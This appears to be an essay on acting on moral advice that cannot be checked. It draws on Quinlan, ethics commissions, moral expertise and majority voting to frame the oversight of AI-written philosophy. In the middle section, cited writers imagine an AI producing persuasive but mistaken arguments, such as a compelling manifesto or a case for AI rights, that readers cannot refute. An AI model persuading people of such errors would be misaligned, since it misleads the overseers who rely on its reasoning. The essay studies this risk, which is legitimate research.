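# Acting on expert moral advice that nobody can verify: what ethics commissions, hospital committees and courts offer the oversight of AI-written philosophy

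## Moral questions without an answer key, and the bodies that decide them

Bioethics commissions, hospital ethics committees, appellate courts and constitutional courts all have to settle moral questions on which informed people disagree, and they cannot learn from later events whether they settled them well. In January 1976, for example, the Supreme Court of New Jersey faced the question of whether a hospital may switch off the respirator that keeps an unconscious patient alive if her family asks for it and her doctors refuse.

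In April 1975, Karen Ann Quinlan, aged twenty-one, stopped breathing for at least two periods of fifteen minutes. The lack of oxygen left her in a persistent vegetative state. She slept and woke, blinked and cried out, but as far as the neurologists could tell, she was aware of nothing. Her father, Joseph Quinlan, asked a court to make him her guardian, with explicit power to end all extraordinary treatment. Her doctors, the hospital and the county prosecutor opposed him. The trial judge, Robert Muir, refused the request, reasoning that society leaves such decisions to doctors.

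In *In re Quinlan* (1976) the New Jersey Supreme Court granted the father's request, which Muir had refused. Chief Justice Richard Hughes wrote that a ruling on "underlying human values and rights" must answer to the community's moral judgment as well as to medicine, and that judges could not delegate that task. The court reasoned that the state's interest in preserving life weakens, and the patient's right to privacy grows, as treatment becomes more invasive and the prognosis worsens. At some point the right prevails, but no one could determine that point from the medical record.

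The record did contain predictions that time could test. According to testimony reprinted in the Center for Practical Bioethics' *Case Study*, Quinlan would very probably die soon after the respirator was removed and would never regain consciousness. Doctors disconnected it in May 1976, but she kept breathing unaided and lived until June 1985, without ever regaining consciousness. Neither outcome helped answer the question before the court. Her survival gave neither critics nor defenders of the ruling a reason to change their minds about whether removing the respirator was wrong.

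Whether the respirator might be removed is a normative question, one about what ought to be done or valued rather than what is the case. The forecasts could be verified, meaning checked for correctness, because they had a ground truth, an independent answer that anyone could compare them with. The philosopher Thomas Nagel makes the same distinction in *Moral Epistemology* (1995), writing that moral conclusions are about what to do, even though they may rest partly on facts. The court's order rested on a fact, the prognosis, and would have lost its basis if the prognosis had been wrong, but even a correct prognosis did not settle the moral question.

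Ground truth can be missing in more than one way, and the Quinlan case includes all of them. Sometimes the answer becomes known only later, as with the forecast of Quinlan's death. Nobody could verify that forecast when it was made, but a hospital that collects such forecasts can compare them with what happened and learn which doctors to believe.

Sometimes a question has an answer that nobody can check. The court told the family to judge whether Quinlan, if she could choose, would have refused further treatment. Presumably there was a fact about that, but her earlier remarks to friends were too thin to count as proof, and she never regained consciousness to say. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives simpler examples in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026): stars that have receded beyond the visible universe still exist, and no leprechaun appeared in the author's bedroom two minutes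 ago, made a cup of soup and vanished. Most people would say they know both things, even though they can't check either.

There may also be no answer to find. Nagel treats the question of whether moral judgments have any objective basis as the central issue of ethical theory, and the encyclopedia entry *Ethics* includes the existence of objective moral facts among the questions that moral epistemology has to study. A judge gets no feedback in either case, and so cannot tell whether the moral truth is hidden or does not exist. The difference affects what "good judgment" could mean. If there is a hidden truth, it makes sense to ask who is more likely to find it. Otherwise, a good judgment has to be something else, perhaps one that the people affected could accept after hearing the reasons.

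Moral arguments can still be criticized. Nagel describes the usual method, which is to state a general principle and test it on other cases where intuitions are clearer. The New Jersey court did this when it compared Quinlan with a competent patient, dying of cancer and in great pain, whom no doctor would keep on a respirator against his will. It saw "no thread of logic" separating the two choices. Anyone who rejects the ruling then has to find a difference, and an obvious one is that the cancer patient can speak for himself. Nagel thinks new evidence overturns moral orthodoxies less easily than scientific ones, but new arguments can overturn them, as they did with the acceptance of inherited social inequality. Testing principles against cases mostly detects inconsistency, so two consistent positions can pass every such test and still contradict each other.

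### Four kinds of body

| Body | Who sits | What it decides | Does the result bind? | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioethics commission | Appointees from medicine, law, religion and other fields; few professional ethicists | What policy or law to recommend on a topic | No | The government or legislature it advises, which may ignore it; a later commission |
| Hospital ethics committee | Physicians, social workers, lawyers, theologians | What to recommend for a particular patient; hospital policy | Usually not | The patient, family or treating physician; a court |
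| Appellate court | A panel of judges | Whether a lower court's decision stands | Yes, on the parties and on lower courts | A higher court; the same court later; often the legislature |
| Constitutional review body | Usually judges | Whether a law or official act fits the constitution | Usually yes, on government as well | The same body later; a constitutional amendment; in some countries an ordinary law |

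The philosopher Dan Brock reports in *Public Moral Discourse* (1995) that professional ethicists were only a small minority on the main American commissions, and he defends the arrangement. He argues that ordinary people reason about ethics all the time and that trained philosophers use the same method more carefully. Members from many fields, in his view, supply the experience that a policy recommendation needs. The best-known of these commissions, the President's Commission for the Study of Ethical Problems in Medicine, worked from 1980 to 1983. Seven of the eleven members listed in its report *Deciding to Forego Life-Sustaining Treatment* (1983) were physicians. The philosophers were on the staff, and Brock was one of them, so he is partly judging his own work when he praises how commissions reason.

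Hospital committees are more directly involved in patient care. The Institute of Medicine's *Society's Choices* (1995), the volume for which Nagel and Brock wrote their papers, lists their three jobs as making hospital policy, educating staff, and consulting on the care of individual patients.

The two kinds of court overlap. New Jersey's judges decided an appeal by finding a constitutional right. The U.S. Supreme Court also does both, and its best-known case on stopping treatment complicates the last column of the table. In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), the parents of Nancy Cruzan, whom a car accident had left in the same condition as Quinlan, wanted to end her artificial feeding, but staff at the state hospital refused to do so without a court's approval. The parents lost. The justices held, five to four, that a state may insist on clear evidence of what the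 patient herself wanted, as Ballotpedia's entry on the case records. Missouri's own courts later granted the parents' request on new evidence, according to EBSCO's account of the case. This did not require a change to the constitutional rule, which concerned proof of the patient's wishes.

### Advising and deciding

An adviser offers a conclusion that the listener is free to reject, while a body that decides changes what other people may or must do, whether or not it has persuaded them. Seven years after the New Jersey court decided *In re Quinlan*, the President's Commission took up the same question and concluded that competent, informed patients may refuse treatment and allow themselves to die. It also urged hospitals to set up internal review for patients who cannot choose for themselves, but it declined to judge any particular future case or to write a guidebook of morally correct choices.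 The Commission's report alone did not stop any respirator, whereas the court's order gave civil and criminal immunity to everyone who took part in withdrawing treatment.

Advice can still have wide influence. The President's Commission had no regulatory power, as Weiss (2023) points out in *Presidential Advisory Commission Studies Medical and Research Ethics*, and its legal authority ran out on 31 March 1983, the date on the covering letter of its *Summing Up* (1983). Brock reports that its proposed definition of death nevertheless became law in nearly all the states, but legislatures had to enact it, and any of them could have declined.

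In practice, the line between advising and deciding can blur. The New Jersey court took the idea of an ethics committee from an article by the pediatrician Karen Teel, who described such committees as closer to advisory bodies than to enforcing ones. The judges liked the way a committee spreads responsibility, and compared it to having several judges decide an appeal. But their order made the committee's agreement a condition of legal protection. Once the family agreed, and the attending doctors had concluded that Quinlan would not recover and that the apparatus should be removed, the doctors had to consult the committee. If it agreed that there was no reasonable possibility of recovery, the respirator could be removed and nobody would be liable. The judges had answered the moral question themselves and asked the committee only about the prognosis, even though its members might include theologians.

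The distinction between deciding and advising matters because a bad decision takes effect at once, while bad advice does harm only if somebody accepts it. How well the recipient can guard against bad advice depends on whether they can tell it from good advice. A minister who cannot judge a commission's argument, and adopts its conclusion because the members are eminent, has in effect let the commission decide. Whether some people's moral judgment deserves that kind of trust is disputed.

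### Why philosophy written by AI raises the same problem

Someone who has to act on AI-written philosophy, meaning an AI system's arguments and conclusions on philosophical questions, is in much the same position as that minister. They lack a check that mathematics has. A proof can be extremely hard to find, but once it is written in a formal language, a program can confirm that each step follows from the earlier ones. People still have to make sure that the formal statement is the theorem they cared about, but they do not have to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof.

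No program checks an argument about when a patient may be allowed to die. A reader has to evaluate it, which may be no easier than writing it. Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, gave an early written statement of this doubt in the discussion of an essay he published in December 2022 (Leike 2022). The essay explained his optimism about the company's plan for making AI systems behave as intended. Part of the plan was to have AI do much of the research, and it relied on the premise that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. When a reader asked about philosophy, Leike was less optimistic. He replied that evaluation in philosophy is often much harder, and "I'm not sure that it's always easier than generation." He could easily imagine a charismatic AI-written manifesto that persuades people and is very difficult to refute, but he found it harder to imagine the same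 for claims about mathematics, algorithms or data.

Leike did not think this ruled out the plan. He expected that preventing the worst alignment failures would require solving fairly few new philosophical problems, and thought that some questions, such as which beings count morally, could wait. His questioner replied that needing to solve even a few was still a problem, and that people would soon hear persuasive arguments for giving AI systems rights and could not simply put off responding. The questioner also distinguished a project that visibly fails from one that seems to succeed while people accept persuasive errors. The second kind of failure tends to come to light in engineering when something breaks, but in philosophy it might never be noticed.

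The exchange was informal, and Leike offered an untested intuition. AI systems have also improved enormously in the four years since. But his doubt was about the people reading the argument. A more capable author doesn't make them better readers, and could make an error harder for them to spot.

In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), Wei Dai, a longtime writer on the subject, compares AI philosophy to the hands drawn by image generators, which at the time were notorious for having four or six fingers. Dai expected the hands to improve, because anyone can see a bad hand and so developers get quick feedback. They get no such feedback on bad philosophy. A later comment under the post notes that the hands had improved a lot, which is consistent with the part of the comparison that can be tested. One commenter objected that philosophy is not special, because an AI system could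 also propose economic policies that look good but are bad. Dai answered that a country can probably recover from a bad economic policy. Another difference is that a failed economic policy usually shows up in the statistics sooner or later.

Bentham's Bulldog agrees that the answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable, but holds that people recognise good philosophy more easily than they produce it. It takes less talent to see that Derek Parfit, a leading moral philosopher of the last century, did very good work than to match it. That seems right, and several proposals for getting good philosophy out of AI systems depend on something like it. Joe Carlsmith writes more cautiously in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026). He expects sufficiently advanced systems to be able to do such philosophy, but worries more about whether they will be disposed to, a problem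 that gets worse if ethics is especially hard to evaluate.

Leike and Bentham's Bulldog disagree partly about what the reader is supposed to recognise. Seeing that Parfit is very good means recognising skill: clear distinctions, objections met, few careless steps. A reader can recognise that skill without knowing whether his conclusions are true, and Bentham's Bulldog concedes that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree. Similarly, someone can read Hughes's New Jersey opinion closely, find no bad step in the argument, and still believe that the respirator should have stayed on.

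## Moral expertise and the right to decide

A court has governance authority, a claim to be obeyed because it holds a recognised role in deciding, whether or not it knows more. A hospital that disagrees with Hughes's opinion therefore still has to obey the court's order. A surgeon has content authority, a claim to be believed because of greater knowledge of the matter. A patient who trusts the surgeon's diagnosis believes it, but the surgeon cannot order her to have the operation. If I accept your content authority, I accept whatever you tell me on the subject without working through the reasons.

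The idea of governance authority draws heavily on the work of the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argued that an authority is justified when following it helps people act on the reasons they already have better than following their own judgment would. Superior knowledge is only one way to meet that condition. An authority can also meet it by setting a rule about which side of the road to drive on, because it matters far more that drivers use the same side than that they use the better one.

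A structural engineer who says a footbridge will carry two hundred people has content authority. A town official who cannot follow the calculation has good reason to believe the engineer, because bridges built on such calculations mostly stand, and everyone notices when one falls. But it is the town, not the engineer, that can close the bridge, and people then have to keep off it even if the town has misread the engineer's report.

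A judge's order, by contrast, binds the losing side unless a higher court changes it, even if that side's lawyer knows more about the statute than the judge does. Judges usually know a lot of law, so they also have some content authority about what statutes and precedents contain, but that knowledge is not what makes their orders binding.

Ethicists are the difficult case. The Danish Council on Ethics has seventeen members who advise parliament, ministers and public authorities, but it has no legislative, executive or judicial functions. If a minister ought to adopt its view on gene editing, for example, the reason must be its arguments or its members' content authority. Some ethics bodies do have governance authority. A research ethics committee that can block a study applies rules to cases, much as a building inspectorate does, and its members need to know the rules and the science. The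 law that set up Britain's former Animal Procedures Committee required at least one member to be a lawyer but did not require any to be a philosopher, although a philosopher usually sat on it.

Philosophers often give advice of this kind. In a 2021 survey of philosophers by Yarden Niv and Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, about a third said they had served as expert advisers at least once. This does not show whether anyone should believe them because they are philosophers.

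### The missing track record

Sceptics about moral expertise argue roughly as follows:

1. Someone who cannot follow an expert's reasoning should believe the expert only if outsiders can check how often the expert has been right.
2. Moral judgment leaves no record that outsiders can check.
3. So nobody should believe a moral claim merely because an expert in ethics makes it.

The philosopher Sarah McGrath contrasts ethicists with weather forecasters. If two forecasters disagree about tomorrow's rain, anyone can look up which of them has been right more often, but nobody can do that for two ethicists who disagree about euthanasia. There may still be moral truths, and some people may be much better than others at finding them, but the rest of us could not pick those people out.

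The demand for a track record is too strict. Alvin Goldman, who studied how laypeople can choose between rival experts, thought that past performance was the best evidence but not the only kind. Laypeople can also look at how the experts handle each other's objections and whether either has a stake in the answer. Economists' records are also hard to judge, because unemployment may fall after a reform for unrelated reasons, but governments still consult them.

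A sceptic can still object that no one has confirmed that people who argue well about ethics tend to be right. Skill in argument is a good sign in engineering because people have been able to confirm this for engineers. Some evidence about philosophers is also discouraging. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers and other people pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders, such as diverting a runaway trolley to save five people and pushing a man in front of it to save them. The order should make no difference, but it swayed the philosophers about as much as everyone else, despite their training. This is one of the few moral mistakes that a researcher can detect without knowing the right answer.

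Even if moral judgment itself leaves no record, moral advice usually contains predictions that outsiders can score, as they could the forecasts about Quinlan. An ethicist who opposes payment for kidneys may predict that only the poor will sell, while one who favours it may predict that waiting lists will shrink. An adviser whose forecasts keep failing deserves less trust. But a good score is weak evidence of good moral judgment, because someone could foresee exactly who would sell and not mind if the poor were exploited.

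*Moral experts as members of ethics commissions as seen through the prism* (2022) proposes a different check, based on John Rawls's notion of a comprehensive doctrine, a religious or philosophical outlook that covers much of what matters in life. Each doctrine has its own standards, which work somewhat like independent checks. Catholics can tell who reasons well about Catholic teaching, and utilitarians, who judge acts by their effect on everyone's welfare, can tell when another utilitarian has left somebody's welfare out. This seems right, and it would let a government find capable people without first deciding which doctrine is true. It is less help to a minister who holds neither doctrine. If the best Catholic and the best utilitarian disagree about research on embryos, she has good evidence that both are capable but no reason yet to believe one over the other.

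### Borrowing someone else's judgment

Moral deference is adopting a moral view because someone else holds it, without seeing the reasons for it oneself. Bernard Williams thought that a student plainly should not defer to a professor of ethics in this way, because the student has to follow the professor's reasoning rather than just accept the answer. David Enoch disagreed in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), basing his argument on a story.

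In Enoch's example, the narrator, an Israeli, has noticed that he tends to support his country's wars when they break out, then within a few weeks comes to think them wrong and is ashamed of having backed them. His colleague Alon criticises each war from the first day. When another war begins, it seems justified to the narrator but not to Alon, and the narrator has to cast the deciding vote on funding it. Enoch stipulates that Alon knows no relevant facts that the narrator lacks. He argues that the narrator should still vote as Alon advises, because acting on the less reliable judgment would needlessly risk wronging other people.

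Hardly anyone would want the narrator to vote for the war, but a sceptic can accept his vote and dispute the reason for it. All the narrator's evidence about Alon comes from his own later opinions, so he knows only that Alon's opinions predict what his own will be a few weeks later. The most likely explanation is that Alon stays calm when everyone else is caught up in patriotic feeling. People give a sober friend their car keys for a similar reason, not because the friend knows more about driving. The story also depends on the narrator eventually judging for himself, so it gives little guidance to someone who has to choose an adviser but will never be able to assess the reasons.

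Enoch could answer that calm second thoughts are evidence about morality, in which case Alon does have a track record, even if only the narrator knows it. Societies have second thoughts too. In 1966 Peter Buxtun, a junior venereal disease investigator at the U.S. Public Health Service, objected to the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated to observe the disease. A government panel of experts let the study continue in 1969. Almost everyone now thinks that Buxtun was right and the panel was wrong. So something like a moral track record can exist, but it may take decades to form, and people judge it by their present opinions, which may also be wrong.

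Paulina Sliwa defends deference with more ordinary examples in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012). It would be absurd to phone an adviser about whether to ruin a new suit by rescuing a drowning child. But a couple may sensibly ask their siblings whether it is fair to expect the richer set of parents to pay more for the wedding, and a journalist may ask a friend how much to tell her family about a dangerous assignment. The sceptic replies that much of what these people want to know is factual, such as how the parents will react. They also seem to have partly decided already and to be checking for anything they have missed, so in the end they act on their own reasons.

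I think that reply covers most such conversations, but people sometimes ask a wiser friend "would that be fair?" and act on a bare yes or no. They have usually known the friend for years, however, and have watched her deal with her own family. A minister reading a commission's report does not know its members in this way.

Deference is also more troubling in a minister, because she decides for other people. Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher who defends expert ethics commissions, argued in 1988 that they do not threaten democracy, since elected leaders remain free to reject their advice. But a leader who cannot follow the argument must either do without the advice or take it on trust, and taking it on trust gives a few unelected people extra influence over a question that voters and their representatives were meant to settle. This worry applies to a ruling on how much risk commuters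 should bear, but not to an engineer's estimate of the chance that a bridge will fall. In an evaluation that Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics commissioned in 2015, some of the Council's intended readers did find its reports too difficult.

One proposed solution is for ethicists to say only what follows from values the legislature has already adopted. Norway's biotechnology act, for example, lists human dignity, human rights, personal integrity and non-discrimination. Nobody can deduce from that list whether to permit research on embryonic stem cells. Somebody still has to decide what dignity requires and which values should give way when they conflict, so the original moral question remains. Another solution is to hold that an argument citizens cannot understand could never justify a law. The minister then has no need to defer, but the state will miss the right answer if its only proof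 is too complicated for citizens to understand.

### Warnock against Hare and Singer

Mary Warnock, the philosopher who chaired the British inquiry that proposed a limit on embryo research in 1984, denied that there are moral experts. She thought that in matters of birth, death and the family, people will not defer to someone supposedly better at moral judgment. The inquiry's report notes that moral questions involve strong sentiments as well as a calculation of consequences. If moral judgments must take sentiments into account, philosophers have no better access to them than other people do.

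R. M. Hare, who had taught Singer at Oxford, thought moral philosophy could do much more. He wrote in 1977 that if moral philosophers could not help with the problems of medical ethics, they ought to shut up shop. His confidence came from his theory that anyone who makes a moral judgment is committed to applying it to every similar case, including those in which they would be the one to suffer. He believed that a person who thought this through, with full knowledge of what everyone affected wanted, would arrive at a form of utilitarianism. On this view, ethics has a method that yields answers, and people can be better or worse at using it.

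Singer's argument in *Moral Experts* (1972) relies on less theory. Working out what to do takes information, clear concepts and time. Singer thought it would be surprising if people trained in moral argument and paid to think about moral questions were no better at reaching sound conclusions than people with neither advantage.

Singer's claim is hard to deny as a claim about averages, provided there are sound conclusions to reach. But Warnock was also talking about who may settle a question for everyone else, and Singer's argument does not address that. A person can be more likely than her neighbours to reach the correct answer without having any more right to decide. Hare's argument would go further if the theory behind it were secure, because moral advice would become something like calculation and other people could check the working. But most philosophers reject the theory, so to them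 Hare is an expert in utilitarian reasoning whose conclusions they have no reason to take on trust.

### What a hospital's ethicist is an expert in

Hospitals began employing ethics consultants long before anyone had settled this dispute, and the consultants now have to explain what they are for. In 2016, Ana Iltis and Mark Sheehan argued that an ethics expert is an expert in knowing what ought to be done. Anyone who claims to be one must therefore explain either what moral truth is and how people come to know it, or how some other expertise makes a person better at judging what ought to be done. Iltis and Sheehan doubt that consultants can do either, and conclude that nobody should call consultants ethics experts, though they may well be experts in other things.

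Many practitioners would agree. *Philosophers in research ethics committees* reports interviews with philosophers who did not regard themselves as ethics experts, although all of them had joined a committee because of some knowledge or experience of ethics. *The Notion of Neutrality in Clinical Ethics Consultation* treats knowledge of the theories, the literature, the guidelines and the basic law as an unproblematic layer of expertise. The controversial layer is the ability to show that one course of action is morally better than another.

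Lisa Rasmussen argues that ethics consultants can make recommendations without claiming to know the moral truth. She points out that bedside decisions are rarely purely moral, because law, money, psychology and family relations also bear on them. A consultant who has handled many such cases can help people decide better, even though no one can prove which moral theory is correct. Almost anyone would agree, for example, that a decision is bad if it ignores the medical evidence or the patient's culture.

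Rasmussen's critics answer that "better" presupposes a standard. They imagine a woman who is pregnant from a rape. A traditional Catholic ethicist may advise her to continue the pregnancy and a secular colleague may advise her to end it, though both have asked all the right questions. The critics argue that if Rasmussen cannot say which advice is better, the consultant is only a mediator. They also doubt that legal and financial considerations are separate from moral ones, since a doctor may have a moral duty to support a family. Rasmussen replies that she is asking what can justify a recommendation without agreement on the foundations of ethics, and that her critics simply assert that such agreement or proof is necessary.

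The critics are right about the pregnancy, where the question stays open even after everyone has checked that nothing was overlooked. But they admit that they have not yet provided the foundation they demand, and hospitals cannot wait for it. Rasmussen's account works best when the disagreement comes from a missed fact or a misunderstanding between relatives.

Dien Ho proposes arguing from agreed cases, as the New Jersey court did, rather than from foundations. For example, someone who thinks it is wrong to eat dogs, and can find no relevant difference between dogs and pigs, should stop eating pigs. The same critics point out that someone from a society where people eat dogs could accept the comparison and keep eating both.

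Perhaps consultants are experts in what their profession accepts. Shea (2024), in *The Ethics of Clinical Ethics*, distinguishes Real Ethics, whose norms are objective and grounded in moral truth, from Conventional Ethics, whose norms are grounded in the consensus of bioethicists. Shea argues that clinical ethicists mostly practise Conventional Ethics. If so, they have a good claim to content authority, because anybody can look up what the guidelines and the professional literature accept. The drawback, which is close to Shea's own complaint, is that a daughter who asks whether it would be wrong to stop her mother's ventilator wants to know whether it is actually wrong, not whether bioethicists accept it.

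### Who should sit on a commission

People who disagree about moral expertise tend to disagree about who belongs on an ethics commission. Hegstad's *Why Ethics Commissions?* (2024) identifies four models in the literature for a commission's proper role: commission consensus, society-proxy, correctness and deep pluralism. The models differ in how they treat expertise and how they relate the commission to politics and the public, and each points towards a different membership.

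On the correctness model, a commission exists to find the right answer, so it should consist of the people most likely to find it. Singer would presumably want trained philosophers, along with scientists to check the facts. The missing track record then becomes a practical problem, because whoever appoints the members has to recognise good moral judgment in advance, and is likely to see it in people who already agree with them.

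A society-proxy commission tries to reach the view that the public might reach with enough time and information. Its members should therefore be a cross-section of society, including patients and people of various faiths and occupations. An ethicist could sit as one citizen among the others or work on the commission's staff. Warnock's view of moral judgment fits this model fairly well. However, a dozen or so people can represent a country only very roughly.

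In the commission consensus model, advice is valuable because the members have come to agree on it. The members should be different enough for their agreement to be informative, and flexible enough to reach it. Requiring flexibility can exclude people whose convictions don't let them compromise, and their views may be the ones that most need to be heard.

Deep pluralists expect some moral disagreements to survive any amount of discussion. On this view, a commission's seats should go to able defenders of rival outlooks, and the commission need not agree on one position. The President's Council on Bioethics, which first met in 2002 under Leon Kass, partly fit this model because its founding order did not require it to reach consensus, according to The New Atlantis' *On Bioethics in Public*. The proposal to appoint experts from within different comprehensive doctrines would suit such a body.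 Someone would still have to decide which doctrines are reasonable enough to earn a seat, and a council the size of Denmark's has only seventeen seats.

Real commissions seldom follow one model. *Building the Next Bioethics Commission* (Capron, 2017) finds that the first national commission of the 1970s, which had eleven members, set a pattern for American appointments, and that much of this pattern lasted more than four decades. The President's Commission had a majority of physicians, which is hard to justify under any of the four models. Physicians are not a cross-section of society, and they are the best judges of moral questions only if clinical experience is a kind of moral expertise. Some people believe it is, at least for questions that arise in clinics.

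*Taking the Political Context Seriously* (2026) suggests judging commissions by what they contribute to public deliberation. On this view, their most important task is "moral cartography", or setting out the range of serious views on a question, including religious and other comprehensive ones. Outsiders can partly check this work. A Catholic or a utilitarian can read the commission's account of her position and say whether it is fair, even if she cannot verify the recommendation that follows.

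## Consensus, compromise and majority vote

A commission's members have to turn a dozen or so opinions into one piece of advice. They may all agree, settle for something that few of them think best, or take a majority vote. Benjamin (1995), in *The Value of Consensus*, distinguishes these three results, though people often call any of them a consensus.

In a complete consensus, every member accepts the same recommendation for the same reasons. Committees rarely start with one, because people seldom refer a question to a committee unless they disagree about it, but they sometimes reach one, especially if the question is so new that no member arrived with a firm view. In an overlapping consensus, a term Benjamin takes from Rawls, members accept the same recommendation for different reasons. A Catholic and a utilitarian might both insist that researchers obtain a patient's consent, the Catholic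 out of respect for a being made in God's image and the utilitarian because medicine does more good when patients trust it.

Members who compromise each give something up and still think another answer would be better. One of Benjamin's examples is the Warnock inquiry's limit on embryo research. Another is from 1991, when he served on the ethics committee of the United Network for Organ Sharing, which oversees transplants in the United States. The committee had to say how much medical benefit should count against fairness in allocating organs. Its members disagreed, so they gave the two equal status, while admitting that this would not match many people's personal morality. One way to tell a compromise from a consensus is to ask each member privately what they would recommend if the choice were theirs alone. They would all repeat the group's recommendation after a consensus, but not after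 a compromise.

Benjamin thinks a majority vote can represent a whole committee's view only if all the members agreed beforehand to settle the matter by voting, because each preferred losing to deadlock. Without that agreement, the result represents only the view of those who voted for it. A subcommittee of the same transplant committee considered whether abstinent patients with alcoholic liver disease should compete equally for livers. The members split three to two in a straw vote and concluded that they could not in good conscience answer as a group. The final document gave the arguments on both sides.

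Commissions have a practical reason to seek unanimity. Morris Abram, who chaired the President's Commission, and the lawyer Susan Wolf wrote in 1984 that a commission will persuade nobody unless its members are close to unanimous. The pursuit of unanimity affected what the Commission wrote about access to health care. Its staff wanted to assert a right to care, most commissioners did not, and the two groups settled on saying that society has an obligation to provide access. Ronald Bayer objected that this deprived poor patients of the most effective political language they had. Baruch Brody would have preferred the Commission to lay out rival theories of justice and ask the country to choose. Bayer thought the commissioners had given up the better position, an objection he could have made even if they had all sincerely agreed. Brody's objection applies more widely, because any group that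 agrees for the sake of influence is likely to hide the disagreement that readers most need to know about.

### Six votes to five

Brock accepts that a majority may decide whether to spend public money on a park. But he thinks it would be odd, at the least, for a commission to declare by six votes to five that patients have a moral right to forgo life-sustaining treatment. Whether such a right exists depends on the quality of the arguments, and no group has the authority to settle it by vote.

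Courts often announce rights by narrow votes, and the Supreme Court decided Nancy Cruzan's case five to four. But a court has governance authority, so its ruling binds even the judges who voted against it. When a commission splits six to five, the majority's votes can only give readers a reason to believe the conclusion, and the minority's votes are nearly as good a reason to doubt it.

A real commission, the President's Council on Bioethics, came close to Brock's example in its July 2002 report, *Human Cloning and Human Dignity*. The members wrote that they would not bury their differences "in search of a spurious consensus". They unanimously opposed cloning to produce children. On cloning embryos for medical research, ten recommended a four-year moratorium and seven wanted to allow the work under regulation.

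Those figures add up to seventeen, but the President's Council on Bioethics listed eighteen members. Stephen Carter, a law professor at Yale, is the only member in neither group. PBS NewsHour's *President's Council Rejects Complete Cloning Ban* (2002) confirms that one member took no position. The unanimous verdict on cloning children was also seventeen to nil.

The ten in the majority also disagreed among themselves. When the members recorded their ethical views on research cloning, separately from what Congress should do, seven would have permitted it, three favoured a moratorium and seven favoured a ban. So the majority apparently consisted of three people who wanted a moratorium and seven who would have preferred a permanent ban. They called their proposal a compromise, though not merely a compromise, and said they supported it for different reasons.

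The moratorium won because it was the middle option. Ten members preferred it to immediate permission, and presumably ten would also have preferred it to a permanent ban, since the seven who wanted the research to proceed would rather wait four years than have it banned forever. An option can beat each alternative in this way even if few people think it is the best. The ten-to-seven vote therefore shows what the Council could agree to recommend, but it provides very little evidence about the moral status of an embryo.

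Brock could say that the Council followed his advice, because it voted ten to seven on a policy and reported its members' moral disagreement instead of declaring by vote that embryos have rights. But Brock also argues that a commission's policy recommendation is a moral judgment that takes into account everything relevant, including costs, law and politics. On that view, "Congress ought to impose a moratorium" is a moral claim, and the Council announced it by a divided vote. This did not seem absurd, probably because each side set out its case at length and nobody offered the vote count as a reason to believe the conclusion.

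### What a majority is evidence of

Votes can't make a moral claim or a diagnosis true, but a patient whose nine doctors split eight to one still has good reason to believe the eight. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority deserves this kind of trust. His result, now called the jury theorem, applies to a question with two possible answers, one of them right. It assumes that each member of the group has the same chance of choosing the right answer and that the members' errors are independent, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

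Suppose each of three members is independently right with probability 0.6. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.432, because any one of the three could be the member who is wrong. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, more often than any single member. With nine members the figure is about 73%, and it approaches 100% as the group grows. But if each member is right with probability 0.4, adding members makes the group worse, and the majority is right 35.2% of the time with three members and about 27% with nine.

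The same assumptions determine how much evidence a particular result provides. If the two answers seemed equally likely beforehand, each vote for one of them multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote against divides them by 1.5. In a six-to-five result, all but one of the votes cancel out, leaving odds of 1.5 to 1. The majority is then right with probability 0.6, so a reader learns no more than by asking one member. Brock's instinct about the six-to-five announcement was therefore sound even if votes are evidence. A ten-to-seven result would give a probability of about 77%, and seventeen to nil would give more than 99%.

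For a moral question, however, nobody knows whether the right figure is 0.6 or 0.4. Three independent members who are each right with probability 0.6 will be unanimous 28% of the time, and so will three who are each right with probability 0.4. The same holds for every other pattern of votes. On these assumptions, nobody could tell from a commission's voting record whether its members are usually right or usually wrong.

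On some questions, people across whole societies have probably been more likely to be wrong than right. Walker and Lovat (2022), in *The Moral Authority of Consensus*, mention the all-male majorities that condoned slavery and resisted votes for women. Those majorities were large, but their size was no protection against error if most of the voters shared the prejudices of their time.

Independence is also doubtful. Commissioners read the same briefing papers, hear the same witnesses and spend months talking to each other. If two members of a committee of three follow the chair, the committee is right as often as the chair is. Benjamin discusses the psychologist Irving Janis's idea of groupthink, in which members of a close group want unanimity so much that they stop weighing the alternatives realistically. One remedy is for the chair to appoint somebody to argue against the majority. But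 discussion can also make each member more likely to be right, by bringing out a fact or an objection that some had missed. Without ground truth, nobody can tell whether this gain outweighs the loss of independence, or whether members who always vote together share an insight or a mistake.

The theorem also assumes that one of the two answers is right. If a moral question has no right answer, the 0.6 measures nothing. A vote may still be a fair way to end the argument, but it is evidence only of what the members think.

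### Agreement without agreed reasons

People with very different outlooks are less likely to share the same mistakes, so their agreement should count for more. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin saw such agreement in the 1970s as a staff member of the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which wrote rules for medical research. The commissioners usually agreed on recommendations, even quite detailed ones, but the Catholics justified them by Catholic principles and the humanists by humanist ones. Toulmin wrote that, apparently, "they could not agree why they agreed about it."

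Toulmin and Albert Jonsen, a former commissioner, built a theory of ethics partly on this experience. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), they argue that moral understanding lies mainly in recognising clear examples of fairness, cruelty or lying, which even a small child can do. Casuistry means arguing from such settled cases to new ones. It would explain why the commissioners could agree about, say, research on prisoners without first agreeing about God or utilitarianism.

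Beauchamp (1994), in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, replies that cases alone can't settle moral questions. Suppose one person will die without another's bone marrow. However many facts we add, we can't conclude whether the second person ought to donate unless we also assume a value, such as a duty to help. We also need a principle to decide which similarities between two cases matter. The National Commission did publish principles, because Congress had told it to look for them. It listed respect for persons, beneficence and justice.

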